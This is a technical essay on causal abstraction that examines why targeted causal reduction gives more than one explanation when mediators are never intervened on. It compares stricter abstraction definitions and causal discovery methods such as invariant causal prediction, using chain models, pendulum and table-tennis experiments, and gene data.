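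The spring system mostly avoids these problems. Four unequal masses, connected by springs, move freely in a plane. Kekić and colleagues simulated 21 time points, shifted the horizontal and vertical velocity of every mass, and gave the method only the velocities. The positions still affect the motion through the springs, but they can't appear in the explanation. The target was the speed of the centre of mass along a diagonal, and the method had to find two causes. It found the horizontal and vertical velocities of the centre of mass, with weights proportional to the masses. The same answer follows from physics, so the low loss isn't the only evidence for it.

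In a second version, eight equal masses formed two unconnected groups, and the target was the horizontal velocity of their common centre of mass. The method found one cause for each group and ignored the vertical velocities.

Even here, the division into two causes depended on extra penalties against overlapping or very unequal causes. When Kekić and colleagues switched the penalties off for the four masses, the two causes mixed, and horizontal velocities from late in the run appeared in both. (There is also a loose end about the starting velocities, which are random. The paper says that shifts occur at each time step, but the procedure it describes adds the first one at the second time point. If nobody shifted the starting velocities, the change in the centre of mass's velocity since the start would be another exact cause, like X3 − X1 in a chain where nobody shifts X1.)

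### The nonlinear extension and its uniqueness theorem

A linear map can't express that medium values of a variable are good and both extremes are bad. Kekić and colleagues (2025) therefore allow the variable map and the intervention map to be nonlinear, while the step from Z to Y stays linear with normal noise. More flexible maps could also mean more explanations that fit. Their Proposition 4.1 gives conditions under which there is only one:

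1. Each candidate cause is a function of the other candidate causes, plus noise, plus its shift. The variables on the target side also have additive noise. They receive no shifts and don't influence the candidate causes.
2. The noise of the candidate causes is independent of the noise on the target side. It has a joint probability density, and the Fourier transform of that density is never zero.
3. The high-level model is linear with normal noise and meets TCR's other usual restrictions, and α is not zero.
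4. There is an explanation that is exact for every combination of shifts of all the candidate causes, however large.

This explanation is then unique, apart from changes of unit and added constants.

The proof uses only averages. Suppose two candidates for Z both work, and let D be the difference between them. Both must predict the average of Y correctly, so once their units and constants agree, D must average to zero under every shift. A shift moves the noise distribution of the candidate causes without changing its shape. The average of D weighted by the noise density is therefore zero wherever the density is moved, so the Fourier transform of D multiplied by that of the density is zero everywhere. The density's transform is never zero, so D must be zero.

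Uniform noise, unlike normal noise, doesn't meet the Fourier condition. If the noise is uniform over an interval one unit wide, a sine wave with period one averages to zero wherever the interval is, so adding this wave to Z would change none of the averages.

The proof also shows why uniqueness can fail when experimenters shift only some of the candidate causes. The window then slides in only some directions, so D only has to average to zero over the noise of the unshifted variables. In the chain where nobody shifts X3, the difference X3 − X2 is the noise term U3, which averages to zero under every shift of X1 and X2. Adding U3 to X2 gives the other explanation, X3.

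The theorem doesn't guarantee that an exact explanation exists. Kekić and colleagues (2025) prove that one does for a family of systems in which Y is a weighted sum of the candidate causes' noises and shifts, plus its own noise. Their synthetic test used ten random systems from this family, each with nine candidate causes connected by small random neural networks. The experiments shifted all nine causes. With ten million combinations of shifts and 1,024 samples for each, the loss fell nearly to zero and both learned maps converged to the known solution.

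This is good evidence that the algorithm finds the right answer when the conditions of the theorem hold, but none of the ten systems had an unshifted candidate cause. A smaller test with three-variable systems shows that the algorithm can fail even when every candidate cause is shifted. When the shifts were weak compared with the noise, training without the normality penalty produced causes whose distributions had several peaks. Adding the penalty brought the learned maps much closer to the known solution.

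### Shifting actions but not states

In reinforcement learning, a program tries to collect reward and in doing so learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Kekić and colleagues (2025) treat each episode as a run of a low-level model. The states and actions are the candidate causes, the rewards are on the target side, and Y is the total reward. They add a small random shift to each action just before the environment carries it out, and they state that they intervene only on actions, not on states. They make the shifts as large as they can without significantly reducing the reward.

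The uniqueness theorem therefore doesn't apply to these experiments. Its fourth condition requires shifts of every candidate cause, but the experiments never intervene on the states. The states are mediators, since a changed action leads to a different next state, which affects later actions and rewards. The second condition also fails for the pendulum, because the current state and torque fully determine the next state. After the start of an episode, the states have no noise of their own, so the candidate causes have no joint noise density.

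A short linear episode shows what this leaves open. S0 is a random starting state, A0 is an action, S1 is the next state, and experimenters shift only the action:

S0 = U0,  A0 = U1 + i,  S1 = S0 + A0,  Y = S1 + U2.

(A real policy would also make A0 depend on S0.) One explanation with zero loss is Z = S1. Because S1 always equals S0 + A0, Z also equals S0 + A0, or half the sum of all three variables. These versions agree in every run, but plots of their weights would highlight different variables.

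Z = A0 is a different cause that also has zero loss. Here the outcome is Y = A0 + S0 + U2, so the starting state is part of the residual, as U3 is in the chain when Z = X2.

Both problems probably carry over to the reinforcement-learning experiments, though this is an inference from the theorem and the equations, not a result that Kekić and colleagues (2025) report. The systems in these experiments are nonlinear, so competing explanations are unlikely to have exactly equal losses. The choice between them would then depend on small differences in fit, the normality penalty and a general preference for small weights, none of which is evidence about what causes the reward.

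The published state maps are easy to redraw in this way. Each map is a sum of functions of one variable at one time, shown as coloured regions over time and value. At each step, the pendulum's angular velocity changes by a gravity term that depends only on the angle, plus a term that depends only on the torque. The new velocity minus the old velocity minus these two terms is therefore always zero. Adding any multiple of this expression to the map leaves Z the same but changes the pictures for angle, angular velocity and torque. A coloured region shows which states go together with high or low values of Z, but not how much reward would change if somebody moved the pendulum into that region.

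The map for action shifts is more reliable. Its product with α should equal the average effect of each shift on the reward, which the experiments measure directly.

In the appendices of the July 2025 version, Kekić and colleagues discuss limits on the number and range of shifts, but not the unshifted states. One result there assumes that every combination of shifts of the candidate causes can occur. Three of the five authors also co-wrote the earlier TCR paper, which contains the proposition about unintervened variables, but the later paper doesn't connect that proposition to the states of an episode. In the abstract for the 2026 conference version, Kekić and colleagues still say that uniqueness ensures that "learned explanations reflect meaningful causal patterns". That version is the latest entry in ML Anthology's list of Kekić's publications, *Kekić, Armin*, which includes no follow-up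 that shifts states.

### The pendulum policies

The pendulum's motor is too weak to lift it directly, so a policy has to swing it back and forth before balancing it upright. Each episode has 200 steps. Kekić and colleagues (2025) shifted the torque during the first 75 steps and used the reward from the remaining steps as the target. They studied two trained policies, A and B, using 100,000 combinations of shifts and 100 episodes for each.

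In the state maps for policy A, higher reward is associated with pendulums that start at the lower right and swing clockwise, and lower reward with those that start at the lower left and swing counterclockwise. This was surprising because the task is symmetric and the starting positions are uniformly random. The difference must therefore come from the policy.

A direct comparison confirmed it. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain RL Policies*, the slides for the conference paper, give an average reward of −28.01 for starts in the right quadrant and −30.38 for starts in the left one. Each average has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference is roughly 40 times its own standard error. The comparison doesn't use the learned maps, and the ambiguity therefore doesn't affect it. It is also causal evidence, because the simulator chose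 the starting positions at random. (It groups episodes by where they start, not by the direction of the swing, so it supports the part about clockwise motion only insofar as the two go together.)

Shifting the torque alone couldn't have established this finding. The starting position is like S0 in the short episode, where an explanation that leaves S0 out of the cause fits the experiments perfectly. An explanation of policy A that left out the starting side might have had a similarly low loss, but it would have missed the asymmetry. The map was useful because it led to a worthwhile comparison.

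The linear version of TCR missed the asymmetry. Its weights for the first half of the episode were unstable and had no clear pattern, which Kekić and colleagues (2025) attribute to the limits of linear maps. Interchangeable weights on neighbouring time steps could produce the same irregularity, and the published results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

The main finding for policy B, from the map for torque shifts, is that more negative torque would raise the reward, especially towards the end of the period with shifts. On average, policy B lets the pendulum tip over in the positive direction instead of keeping it upright, then applies positive torque to take it through a full rotation, which may explain the finding. The linear version also favours more negative torque. The experimenters did shift the torque, so this conclusion is about a tested intervention and doesn't depend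 on how Z is written in terms of states. Running policy B with more negative torque at the top would test the more specific claim that this correction would stop the tipping, but the paper reports no such run.

### The table-tennis robot

The second task uses a simulated arm with four joints and eight air-driven muscles. A ball gun launches balls, and the arm has to return them to a chosen point on the other side of the table. Kekić and colleagues (2025) shifted the commands that change the muscle pressures, but not the joint angles, joint velocities, measured pressures, or the position and velocity of the ball.

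According to the maps for the ball, the robot does worse when the ball travels towards the outer edge of the table or bounces close to the net. The robot can't affect the ball's flight before contact, and the recorded states end at contact, so the ball isn't a mediator. Its variation comes from the gun. As with the pendulum's starting position, shifting the robot's actions can't show whether this variation belongs in the cause.

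Kekić and colleagues (2025) checked these maps against the positions of 400 balls that the robot missed. More balls passed above the racket than below it, and more passed on the outer side than on the inner side. This only partly supports the finding about the outer edge, because a plot of misses doesn't show what proportion of each kind of ball the robot missed. Comparing the average reward for different launches would be a better check, like the comparison of starting quadrants for the pendulum.

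Padding the data creates a separate risk. An episode usually ends after 90 to 100 steps if the robot hits the ball and after 125 to 135 if it misses, and the method fills the remaining steps up to 150 with zeros. A nonzero recorded ball position at step 110 therefore usually means that the robot missed. A map could use this position to predict a low reward, although the position doesn't cause the miss. The findings above concern the ball's flight and the time around contact, so they don't obviously depend on the padding, but the later parts of the maps are hard to interpret causally.

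The finding about swing timing has the least support. In the map for the joint that drives the swing, reward is high when the arm moves back before the ball arrives and forward as it arrives, and low when the arm moves forward too early. This is plausible, but the paper reports no separate check of it. The joint angle is a mediator that was never intervened on, and it is closely tied to the joint velocity and muscle pressures at neighbouring steps, so a different map could fit about equally well. Experimenters could test the map in a simulator by shifting the joint angle directly at chosen moments and seeing whether the reward changes as the map implies.

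## Do stricter definitions of causal abstraction remove the ambiguity?

TCR accepts both X2 and X3 as the cause of Y because it builds on the exact transformation, a fairly permissive test of whether two causal models agree. Some stricter tests accept fewer explanations, but they differ in which ones they accept. If experimenters set X2 to fixed values instead of shifting it, only X2 remains, while the strictest definitions reject both X2 and X3.

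### Dropping a variable that nobody intervenes on

Rubenstein and colleagues prove in Theorem 10 that marginalising out variables that are never intervened on gives an exact transformation. Marginalising out a variable removes it while keeping the joint distribution of the others.

The proof is a substitution. Take the equation of the unwanted variable, insert it wherever that variable appears, and pass its noise on to the variables it directly affects. In the chain, Y = X3 + U4 becomes

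Y = X2 + (U3 + U4).

The intervention map is the identity, because every allowed intervention acts on a variable that is still in the model. The theorem is about hard interventions, but the substitution also works for shifts.

So the theorem allows us to drop X3, which puts U3 in the residual, just as the explanation Z = X2 does. But leaving a model unchanged is also an exact transformation, so the theorem gives no reason to drop X3 rather than keep it. Reducing the model to X2 and Y alone also requires dropping X1, which the theorem permits only if nobody intervenes on X1 either.

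TCR also requires independent noises, whereas Rubenstein and colleagues allow dependent ones and note that Theorem 10 would be false otherwise. Suppose X1 is never intervened on and affects Y both directly and through X2, so that X2 = X1 + U2 + i2 and Y = X1 + X2 + U4. Dropping X1 puts U1 into the noise of both X2 and Y. In this system, Y rises by 1.5 units per unit of X2 in runs without interventions but by only 1 unit when an intervention shifts X2, so TCR rejects Z = X2 even though Theorem 10 permits it.

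### Fixing X2 instead of shifting it

Suppose experimenters make only hard interventions on X2, which set it to fixed values, and interventions on Z must be hard too. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that a do-intervention always holds at least one variable constant. So if every high-level variable still varies under a low-level intervention, that intervention can't correspond to a do-intervention in the high-level model.

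Take any weighted sum Z = t1X1 + t2X2 + t3X3. When someone fixes X2 at x, it becomes

Z = t1U1 + t2x + t3(x + U3),

which has variance t1² + t3². Y varies as well, so Z has to be the constant one, and this requires t1 = t3 = 0. X2 is then the only explanation up to a change of units. X3 fails because fixing X2 does nothing about U3. (If U3 is always zero, X3 equals X2 in every run and passes too.) On the farm, a pump that tops up the field to a fixed amount of water is a hard intervention on X2. Rain still makes the soil moisture vary, so nobody has fixed the moisture.

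By the same calculation, if experimenters only ever fix X3, then X3 is the only single cause that passes. If they fix X2 in some runs and X3 in others, or X1 in some and X2 in others, no single cause passes and the small model needs both variables. Adding hard interventions on X3 to those on X2 therefore reduces the number of single-cause explanations from one to none, whereas adding shifts of X3 to shifts of X1 and X2 reduces it from two to one. A shift of X2 has the same effect on X3 as an equal shift of X3 itself, but fixing X2 is not equivalent to fixing X3, because X3 still depends on U3.

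### Beckers and Halpern's hierarchy

Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue in *Abstracting Causal Models* that exact transformations are too easy to find. In their most extreme example, two unrelated models each have noise that always takes the same value, and nobody intervenes on either. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, under a variable map that sends every input to the one state the other model can reach. They propose a series of stricter definitions, all for hard interventions.

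A *uniform transformation* must work for every distribution of the low-level noise, with a suitable high-level distribution for each. Beckers and Halpern prove that this is equivalent to having a function that maps low-level noise to high-level noise so that the two models agree in every run. If we extend this requirement to shifts, both explanations meet it.

The average of X2 and X3 also passes. Its cause and residual are correlated because they share U3, but Beckers and Halpern don't require independence. Requiring agreement in every run therefore can't replace TCR's independence condition.

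Combining the two conditions reduces the ambiguity. Suppose we require Z and the residual to be independent for all distributions of the low-level noises, provided the noises are independent of one another. This eliminates most of the circle of mixed solutions, because they rely on covariances that cancel only at particular variances. For −0.2X2 + 0.6X3 + 0.6X4, the two contributions to the covariance were −0.24 and +0.24. If the variance of U3 doubles, they become −0.48 and +0.24, so Z is no longer independent of the residual. Only the solutions that put each noise entirely in the cause or entirely in the residual meet the requirement at all variances.

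An *abstraction* removes the freedom to choose the intervention map, because the variable map now determines it. Suppose someone fixes X2 at 5. List every low-level state in which X2 is 5, and compute the high-level state for each. If the result is exactly the set of states in which Z is 5, the intervention counts as fixing Z at 5. If every high-level state is still possible, it counts as doing nothing. For the chain, this gives:

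| Low-level intervention | Translation if Z = X2 | Translation if Z = X3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fix X1 at 5 | do nothing | do nothing |
| Fix X2 at 5 | fix Z at 5 | do nothing |
| Fix X3 at 5 | do nothing | fix Z at 5 |

All three interventions change Y, so every "do nothing" in the table is a wrong prediction. Z = X2 is an abstraction if experimenters may fix only X2, and Z = X3 is one if they may fix only X3.

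A *strong abstraction* requires every conceivable intervention on the high-level model to have a low-level counterpart. For Z = X3, interventions on X3 must therefore be permitted, since Z can't be fixed without them. Z = X3 still fails, because the definition also covers every low-level intervention that the variable map can translate. One of these is fixing X2, which translates to "do nothing" but changes Y. Z = X2 fails in the same way when X3 is fixed. No weighted sum of X1, X2 and X3 is a strong abstraction of the chain, because whatever the weights, fixing a single variable translates to "do nothing" for at least two of the three.

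Beckers and Halpern describe a similar failure in an example from physics. The low-level model contains an object's velocity, height and mass, and the high-level model its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing only the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, so the definition treats it as no intervention in the high-level model, even though it changes both energies. They keep the high-level model by disallowing interventions on mass alone, but the result is not a strong abstraction.

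A *constructive abstraction* is a strong abstraction in which each high-level variable has its own separate group of low-level variables, with any leftover variables marginalised out. Beckers and Halpern expect this to be the most common kind in practice and state that all the examples of Rubenstein and colleagues belong to it. Taken literally, the claim about the examples can't be right for Theorem 10. If we drop X3 and keep X1, X2 and Y, fixing X3 translates to "do nothing" but changes Y, so the result isn't even a strong abstraction. The claim does hold for a companion theorem about variables that affect no others, since dropping those can't cause this problem.

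Beckers and Halpern also conjecture that, under minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. Wentworth doubts this in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, and the comments on the post include a proposed counterexample in which the low-level model shuffles some variables and the high-level model puts them back in order. Another commenter asks whether the noises must also fall into separate groups. The definition of constructive abstraction doesn't mention this requirement, but it makes a large difference in the chain.

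### Making the noise follow the alignment

Kekić and colleagues impose such a condition in Proposition D.3, which shows that their unique explanation comes with a noise map under which the two models agree in every run. The noise of the cause depends only on the noises of cause-side variables, and the residual depends only on those of target-side variables. X2 and X3 both meet this condition, each under its own alignment, so it rules out neither of them, but it rules out nearly everything else.

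To see why, suppose we require every explanation to have a noise map of this kind. Each private noise must then go entirely into the cause or entirely into the residual, so only the corners remain. If a variable's noise goes into the residual, the variable is on the target side and can't appear in the formula for Z.

In the chain with two unintervened mediators, one of the four corners is Z = X2 + X4 − X3. This explanation is ruled out because U3 is in the residual but X3 appears in Z. The same argument works for any number of mediators. Let zj be 1 if the noise of mediator j is in the cause and 0 if it is in the residual. The weight of mediator j in Z is zj − z(j+1), or just zj for the last mediator. If zj is 0 and z(j+1) is 1, mediator j belongs to the target side but has weight −1 in Z, so the explanation is ruled out. Therefore, if one mediator's noise is in the residual, the noises of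 all later mediators must be there too.

The only remaining choice is where along the chain to switch from cause to residual. With k mediators there are k + 1 places to switch, and each makes a single variable the cause. For two mediators and shifts of X1 and X2, the possible requirements compare as follows.

| Requirement on the high-level noises | Explanations left |
|---|---|
| The models agree in every run, and the noises may be dependent | every choice of z3 and z4 |
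| The noises are independent, given normal noise with variance 1 | a circle |
| The noises are independent for all low-level noise distributions | 4 |
| The noises follow the same alignment as the variables | 3 (X2, X3 and X4) |

The alignment condition also removes the contrasts that arise when experimenters skip an earlier variable. If they shift X2 and X3 but not X1, the extra explanation was X3 − X1, which uses X1 although U1 is in the residual. In the chain with one mediator, shifting X3 alone is now enough to single out X3, whereas the uniqueness theorem required shifts of all three variables. (This is special to chains. If a separate, unshifted variable also affects Y directly, its noise can still go either way.)

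All of this requires no new experiment, which is convenient but also a reason for caution. The condition is a rule about what a readable summary should look like. The rule is sensible, since few people would want X2 + X4 − X3 as a cause, but no data support it over the alternatives.

### Soft interventions on both levels

*Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extends Beckers and Halpern's definitions to interventions that replace a variable's equation without giving the variable new causes. Shifts and hard interventions are special cases. Kekić and colleagues describe their Proposition D.3 as an instance of *low soft abstraction*, the weaker of the two definitions in Massidda and colleagues' paper.

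Low soft abstraction requires agreement in every run and adds a condition on which values remain possible after an intervention. That condition determined the intervention map for hard interventions. It rules nothing out for shifts, because a normally distributed variable can still take any value after a shift, so X2 and X3 both pass.

Massidda and colleagues also show that a hard intervention at the low level can be soft at the high level. Their example is a circuit that adds two bits. The low-level model has a carry bit and a last bit, and the high-level model has a single integer, Y3 = Y1 + Y2. Fixing the last bit at 1 replaces this equation with Y3 = 2Y1Y2 + 1, which still varies with the inputs.

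Something similar happens in the chain when we fix X2 at 5 and take Z to be X3. The intervention replaces the equation for Z with Z = 5 + U3. If the high-level model allows interventions of this kind and keeps U3 as a separate part of the noise of Z, X3 is again a consistent choice for Z. So the earlier result, that hard interventions on X2 leave X2 as the only consistent choice, depends on requiring the high-level interventions to be hard as well.

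Massidda and colleagues address a different ambiguity. Even for a fixed variable map, several intervention maps may fit, because two soft interventions on the high-level model can be identical except at combinations of values that never occur. Their stronger definition, *soft abstraction*, therefore compares the equations at every setting of the variables, including impossible ones. They prove that the intervention map is then unique for a given variable map, but this doesn't determine which variable map to use.

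Soft abstraction is too demanding to be useful in the chain. If Z = X3, the comparison fails even without interventions, because X3 = X2 + U3 and the high-level model doesn't contain X2. If Z = X2, it fails because the equation for Y depends on X3. A summary with a single cause has to skip some link of the chain, which this definition doesn't allow.

### Remembering or averaging over the dropped variable

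Willig, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Do Not Marginalize Mechanisms, Rather Consolidate!*, object that marginalising out a variable also deletes every possible intervention on it. They propose to consolidate instead, which means removing the variable but keeping a conditional branch for each intervention. In the chain, the equation for Y becomes

Y = c + U4 if someone fixes X3 at c, and Y = X2 + U3 + U4 otherwise.

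If nobody can intervene on X3, the branch disappears and consolidation reduces to marginalisation. Willig and colleagues give the example of a milling cutter that loses an average of 15 percent of its sharpness per day until someone grinds it, which resets the sharpness to 1. The consolidated model replaces the daily equations with a single formula, 0.85 to the power of the number of days since the last grinding. The formula is short because only the most recent grinding matters. They acknowledge that, in general, the branches can hinder simplification.

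For a shift, the consolidated equation is Y = X2 + U3 + i3 + U4. A model that keeps only X2 and Y can then correctly predict the effect of mulch, which the ordinary model with Z = X2 gets wrong. A consolidated model that keeps only X3 and Y would be equally accurate, so choosing between them would not change any prediction about an intervention. But in the model that keeps X2, i3 acts on Y without going through Z, which TCR forbids. That model is more a compact simulator than an explanation with one cause. Building it also requires knowing what an intervention on X3 does, and anyone who knows that could already have used it to choose between X2 and X3.

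*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) instead loosens the definition to allow summaries that lose relevant information. Most definitions of abstraction assume that two low-level values with different effects never share a high-level value. In the paper's example, a data scientist groups insurance plans into cheap and expensive ones. One cheap plan leads to an approved claim 90 percent of the time and the other only 10 percent of the time, so "switch to a cheap plan" has no definite effect. Xia and Bareinboim treat this intervention as a random draw from the cheap plans, and the lost detail as noise.

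The result depends on the weights in that draw. Two companies offer the plans. Four in five cheap plans from the first company are the good kind, compared with one in five from the second. With these weights, the approval rate is 74 percent at the first company and 26 percent at the second.

Their framework is for variables with finitely many values, but we can apply the idea to the chain. Suppose experimenters shift X3 by 1 in half of the runs and we still take Z to be X2. The high-level model doesn't distinguish shifted from unshifted runs, so we treat the shift as noise that adds half a unit to Y on average. The model is then correct for the full set of runs, but off by half a unit for the shifted runs and for the unshifted runs taken separately. A definition that allows this averaging would still accept X2 as Z, even though this is the one experiment that could have ruled it out.

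### When the extra interventions are impossible

In a simulation there is little need for a stricter definition, because experimenters can shift X3, and the ordinary consistency test then leaves only X3. Requiring strong abstraction would be worse, since it would also rule out X3 and leave a model with all the original variables. The same applies to neural networks, where researchers can intervene on any internal variable.

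If nobody can intervene on X3 but the low-level equations are known, one can still check strong abstraction and the alignment condition by calculation. Both require only knowledge of the effects of interventions, which one can derive from the equations.

The difficult case is a real system with unknown equations and a mediator that can't be intervened on. A farmer who controls only the gate and the pump can't check whether a model would also be right about direct changes to soil moisture. Under strong abstraction, this farmer would have to reject every single-cause explanation, even though "water delivered causes yield" correctly predicts the result of everything the farmer can do. The weaker definition, abstraction, is more permissive and would select X2 if the farmer could hold the water delivered fixed. But that choice depends on the equipment, because the same definition would select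 X3 for a farmer who could only hold the moisture fixed.

If the farmer can only add water and never hold anything fixed, each definition that covers shifts of X1 and X2 either accepts both X2 and X3 or rejects both, so the definitions don't help us choose between X2 and X3.

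## What can other methods infer when some variables are never intervened on?

TCR summarises a known low-level model. Most scientists don't know the equations of the system they study, so they have to work out from recorded data which variables affect Y. Several methods do this by comparing experiments. These methods have a harder version of the same problem, because if nobody shifts X3, the data from the chain also fit a system in which X3 isn't a cause of Y.

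In this rival system, X1 and X2 have the same equations as before, but Y now influences X3:

Y = X2 + V,  X3 = ½X2 + ½Y + W.

V and W are independent normal noises with mean 0 and variances 2 and ½. In both systems, Y has mean X2 and variance 2 given X2, and X3 has mean (X2 + Y)/2 and variance ½ given X2 and Y. Shifting X1 or X2 doesn't alter these relationships, so the two systems give the same joint distribution of all four variables in every experiment so far. Only a shift of X3 separates them, because it raises Y in the chain but doesn't affect it in the rival. On the farm, the rival would describe a field where bigger plants shade the soil and keep it moist, but the moisture at the probe doesn't affect the plants.

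### Predictors that work in every experiment

If nobody intervenes on Y, the distribution of Y given its direct causes is the same in every experiment. Invariant causal prediction (ICP), introduced in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015), uses this fact to search for those causes. It looks for every set of variables that predicts Y in the same way in all experiments, and reports only the variables that belong to all of these sets. It doesn't need to know which variables the experimenters intervened on.

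One version of the test fits a single linear regression of Y on a candidate set of variables, using all the data, and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each experiment. X1, X2 and X3 form eight candidate sets, including the empty set. The empty set fails because the shifts change the mean of Y. {X1} fails because Y − X1 rises whenever someone shifts X2. {X2} and {X3} both pass, as do the four larger sets, each of which contains X2 or X3. Since {X2} and {X3} have no variable in common, ICP reports no causes.

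This is the most that the data allow without further assumptions, because the data are the same whether the only direct cause of Y is X3, as in the chain, or X2, as in the rival system. Peters and colleagues prove that if the test wrongly rejects an invariant set with probability at most α, then ICP reports only direct causes with probability at least 1 − α. The set of true direct causes is itself invariant, so it survives the test with probability at least 1 − α. When it survives, it contains all the variables ICP reports, since those are the variables common to every surviving set. No method can give this guarantee for both systems and still regularly report X2 or X3.

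The surviving sets contain more information than the empty report. Each includes X2 or X3, so at the same confidence level at least one of the two is a direct cause of Y. Peters and colleagues also keep the regression coefficients of every surviving set. In the chain, only two lists of coefficients survive, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are the two explanations TCR accepts.

With two unintervened mediators, ICP keeps the lists X2, X3 and X4 but rejects the circle of mixtures that TCR also allows. TCR requires the residual to be independent of the weighted sum Z, whereas ICP requires it to be independent of all the variables in the set jointly. The mixtures on the circle meet TCR's requirement only because correlations cancel in the sum, so they fail ICP's stricter one.

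*Invariant Ancestry Search* (Mogensen, Thams and Peters, 2022) gives a formula for what ICP reports with unlimited data. ICP reports a direct cause of Y only if someone intervenes on it, or if it directly affects another cause of Y that someone intervenes on. X3 meets neither condition. If X2 also affected Y directly, ICP would report X2 and leave out X3, although both would then be direct causes.

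A hidden factor that influences both X2 and X3 can let ICP identify X3 even though nobody has shifted it. Suppose U2 and U3 are positively correlated. At a given value of X2, a larger shift means that U2 was probably lower, so U3 and Y were probably lower too. The relation between X2 and Y therefore changes between experiments, and {X2} fails ICP's test. Every set that passes now contains X3, so ICP returns X3. TCR still has two explanations in this system, because it can correct X2 by subtracting a multiple of X3.

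### Reporting all the candidates, or the best predictor

Invariant ancestry search (IAS) addresses ICP's empty reports by reporting every variable that belongs to at least one minimal surviving set. A surviving set is minimal if it stops being invariant when any variable is removed. Mogensen and colleagues, who proposed IAS, prove that every variable it reports is an ancestor of Y, meaning a direct or indirect cause. In the chain, the minimal sets are {X2} and {X3}, so IAS reports both variables. It doesn't report X1, which is also an ancestor, because {X1, X2} is still invariant without X1.

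IAS can call X3 a cause of Y only because it assumes faithfulness, which ICP does not. Under faithfulness, variables are independent only when the causal graph forces them to be, never because separate influences happen to cancel. In the rival system, X2 and Y are independent given X3 only because the two coefficients of ½ and the variances of 2 and ½ cancel exactly. Faithfulness rules out this coincidence, so it rules out the rival system. The assumption is often reasonable, but it is less safe with a small sample, because an influence that almost cancels is then hard to tell from one that is absent.

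Mogensen and colleagues tested IAS on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, using 160 undisturbed samples and 1,479 samples with one gene deleted. To test whether gene A affects gene B, they left out any sample in which either gene had been deleted, so the method's data included no interventions on A. They then checked the result against the held-out deletion of A, counting the pair as correct if the activity of B was in the extreme 1 percent of its undisturbed range.

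IAS found 23 pairs, of which 7 were correct. An earlier ICP analysis of the same data by Peters and colleagues found 8 pairs, of which 6 were correct. Both did far better than random guessing, but most of IAS's pairs were wrong by this standard. The standard may be too strict for indirect causes, because noise at the genes in between can hide their effects. With a much stricter threshold for deciding that the deletions had affected gene B, more than 80 percent of the pairs were correct, but there were at most five.

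A test that misses real differences between experiments accepts sets of variables that aren't invariant. ICP reports only the variables that are in every accepted set, so an extra set can only shorten its list. In IAS, an extra set can add a variable that doesn't affect Y.

Stabilised regression instead aims to predict Y well in new experiments. The method (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2019, *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*) first looks for sets of predictors that give the same average of Y for the same predictor values in every experiment. It then keeps the sets with the smallest prediction errors and averages their predictions. In the chain, X3 predicts Y with half the error variance of X2, so the method keeps the sets that contain X3. Adding X1 or X2 to X3 doesn't improve the prediction, and with enough data their coefficients are zero.

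The preference for X3 isn't evidence that X3 causes Y, since the method would make the same choice in the rival system, where X3 is an effect of Y. Pfister and colleagues allow effects of Y among the predictors if nobody intervenes on those effects or on anything between them and Y. They guarantee good predictions in new experiments only if the experiments so far are varied enough to reveal every relationship that could change. Experiments that shift only X1 and X2 aren't varied enough, because in the rival system the prediction from X3 would fail if someone shifted X3.

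The table shows what each method reports about the chain with unlimited data.

| Method | Shifts of X1 and X2 | Shifts of X1, X2 and X3 |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | no variable | X3 |
| Invariant ancestry search | X2 and X3 | X3 |
| Stabilised regression | X3 | X3 |
| TCR | X2 or X3 | X3 |

All four agree once experimenters shift X3. IAS then reports fewer variables because {X2} no longer predicts Y in the same way in every experiment, even though X2 is still an ancestor of Y. A variable that IAS leaves out may therefore still affect Y.

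### When nobody records the causal variables

So far the data have included X1, X2 and X3 themselves. In causal representation learning, researchers have only measurements that mix the causal variables together, as the pixels of an image mix the positions of several objects, and they try to recover the hidden variables and the causal relations between them. This usually takes more interventions, because an error about the mixing can compensate for an error about the causal relations, so that the wrong model still fits the data.

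Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, give an example with two hidden variables and two measurements. In slightly different notation, it is

H1 = e1,  H2 = −H1 + e2,  M1 = 2H1 − 2H2,  M2 = −H1 + 2H2.

The noises e1 and e2 are independent with variance 1. An experiment on H1 reduces its variance to ¼, and nobody intervenes on H2. Substituting the equation for H2 into the measurements gives

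M1 = 4H1 − 2e2,  M2 = −3H1 + 2e2.

Someone who sees only M1 and M2 could therefore conclude that the hidden variables are H1 and e2, which have no causal connection. Both models give M1 a variance of 20 in undisturbed runs and 8 in the experiment, and the measurements are the same in every other respect. The second model replaces a variable that was never intervened on with that variable's own noise. Non-normal noise wouldn't help distinguish the models, since they give identical measurements in every run.

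A perfect intervention on H2 would distinguish the two models. Like a hard intervention, it cuts H2 off from its usual causes, but the new value may be random. If H2 becomes independent of H1 and has variance 1, the variance of M1 drops to 4 + 4 = 8. The second model can't produce this result by changing e2 alone, because its 4H1 term contributes a variance of 16.

Shifting H2 would not be enough to rule out the second model. The shift enters the equation for H2 together with e2, so the second model remains correct if the shift is counted as a shift of e2. The same problem arises with any number of variables, even if all of them are shifted. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) notes that interventions which only replace the noise can't rule out a false solution with independent variables. *Learning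 Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) likewise finds that such interventions give no information about the causal variables or their structure. TCR can rely on shifts because it has the low-level variables themselves, so no unknown mixing can account for the difference.

For linear systems with linear measurements, Squires and colleagues prove that data without interventions, plus data from one perfect intervention on each hidden variable, are enough to recover the variables and their causal graph. They compare the inverse covariance matrix of the measurements with and without an intervention. An intervention on one variable changes only one equation, so the two matrices differ by at most two simple patterns, one for the old equation and one for the new. After a perfect intervention, the new pattern contains the weights that compute the hidden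 variable from the measurements. A variable that is never intervened on leaves no such pattern. In the worst case, every hidden variable needs its own intervention, as H2 does in the example.

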